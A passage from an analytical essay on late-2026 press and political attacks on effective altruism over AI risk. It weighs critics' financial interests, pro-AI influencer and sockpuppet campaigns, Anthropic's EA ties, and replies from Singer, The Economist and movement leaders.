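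The New Republic accuses the administration of hostility to both effectiveness and altruism, but also thinks effective altruists are prone to defer to a chosen elite. One of its examples is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's retelling of the children's stories with a rationalist Harry, which the magazine says people have used to recruit newcomers. Someone who reads more than 600,000 words about a hero who reasons the way the author recommends may well start to trust the author, but may also learn to reason better. The magazine has no evidence on which happens more often.

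In November 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, which argues that the movement is increasingly concerned only with other effective altruists. It also reports that Manifund, which raises money for EA projects, had hired Caroline Ellison, a former associate of Bankman-Fried who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. The hire caused an uproar. If more of the movement's money does go to insiders, newcomers will have more to lose by disagreeing with them.

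### What each side stood to gain

The administration wanted to avoid regulation. Forlini writes that it feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown could crash a stock market that depends heavily on AI companies. It had also quarrelled with Anthropic, which in February had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. Singer suggests this dispute may be why officials singled the company out.

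Several of the private critics make money from AI. Sacks invests in technology, Huang's company sells AI chips, and Delangue's hosts AI models. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called EA's beliefs "crazy."

Other opponents of regulation had been mocking "doomers" long before Coxon resigned. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link a political group called Leading the Future to several fake accounts on X. One of these, "Doomers are dumb", argued with a self-proclaimed AI sceptic named "Jonathan Doomer". Both accounts had started posting about AI on the same day.

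Wired found that a related group, Build American AI, paid for a campaign by social media influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises the Wired report in Russian. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake America in AI and worries about her children's data. An influencer who reads out the script is repeating a claim she may never have examined, and she has a stronger financial incentive to do so than most students at an EA retreat. Leading the Future says its supporters include leaders of OpenAI and other technology companies. OpenAI says it has no corporate ties to either group and has given them no money.

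Anthropic has interests of its own. Michael argued that fear of AI would help established companies, and strict rules can indeed be harder on new competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to avoid an unpopular label. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruist", and an early employee said that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Yet Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who now works at Anthropic, and Scribner cites a Time report of deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Torres calls Anthropic an EA organisation, in a newsletter that asks readers for paid subscriptions.

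### The replies

Singer answered mainly by describing what EA does for poor people and animals. He reports that the White House memo calls itself opposition research, and that it revives his most controversial remarks on other subjects without showing that they influenced EA. He also says he has never been an AI doomer and has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction.

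Singer cites the 2024 EA Survey to show that the movement isn't fixated on AI. He says 61% of respondents favoured reducing present suffering and 35% favoured long-term causes, but these figures are probably average shares of a budget that respondents divided between causes, in which case many respondents would have funded both. In October he added that most people who are familiar with EA's principles support it. This is weak evidence, because people who like an idea are more likely to read about it.

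In a leader reprinted in the Hindustan Times, The Economist called the charge that EA is a movement of cultish fanatics "too crude". It noted that effective altruists will debate almost any subject, which is unusual for a cult. But it also thought they were too fond of conclusions that most people find perverse, and should more often take such conclusions as a sign of a mistake in the argument. Its greatest worry, which newcomers learning whom to defer to should share, was that a small group might come to believe that only its members could be trusted with AI.

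Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety. He also said EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that the movement could explain itself better. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader or spokesperson, even if that meant its story sometimes went untold.

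None of these replies explains how newcomers come to believe in AI risk. Robinson and Singer both attribute much of the criticism to misunderstanding. That is a fair response to the Post, but Hawking and hbesceli understood the movement very well. Members who get used to this explanation may stop listening to well-informed critics.

Nguyen's account of echo chambers suggests that crude attacks could make this worse. If a newspaper answers an argument about AI with gossip about the author's girlfriend, a student who sees it has good reason to distrust that newspaper, and she may come to distrust more careful critics too. But an attack can also lead her to look up what the critics say, or make her embarrassed to repeat a claim she can't defend.

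So far, the evidence of how EA has responded comes mostly from its leaders' statements to reporters. Robinson cited attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October as a sign of recovery, but a full conference could also reflect curiosity or members uniting defensively. Nobody seems to have asked members whether they trust outsiders less than they did in August, or checked whether introductory courses have added more criticism to their reading lists.
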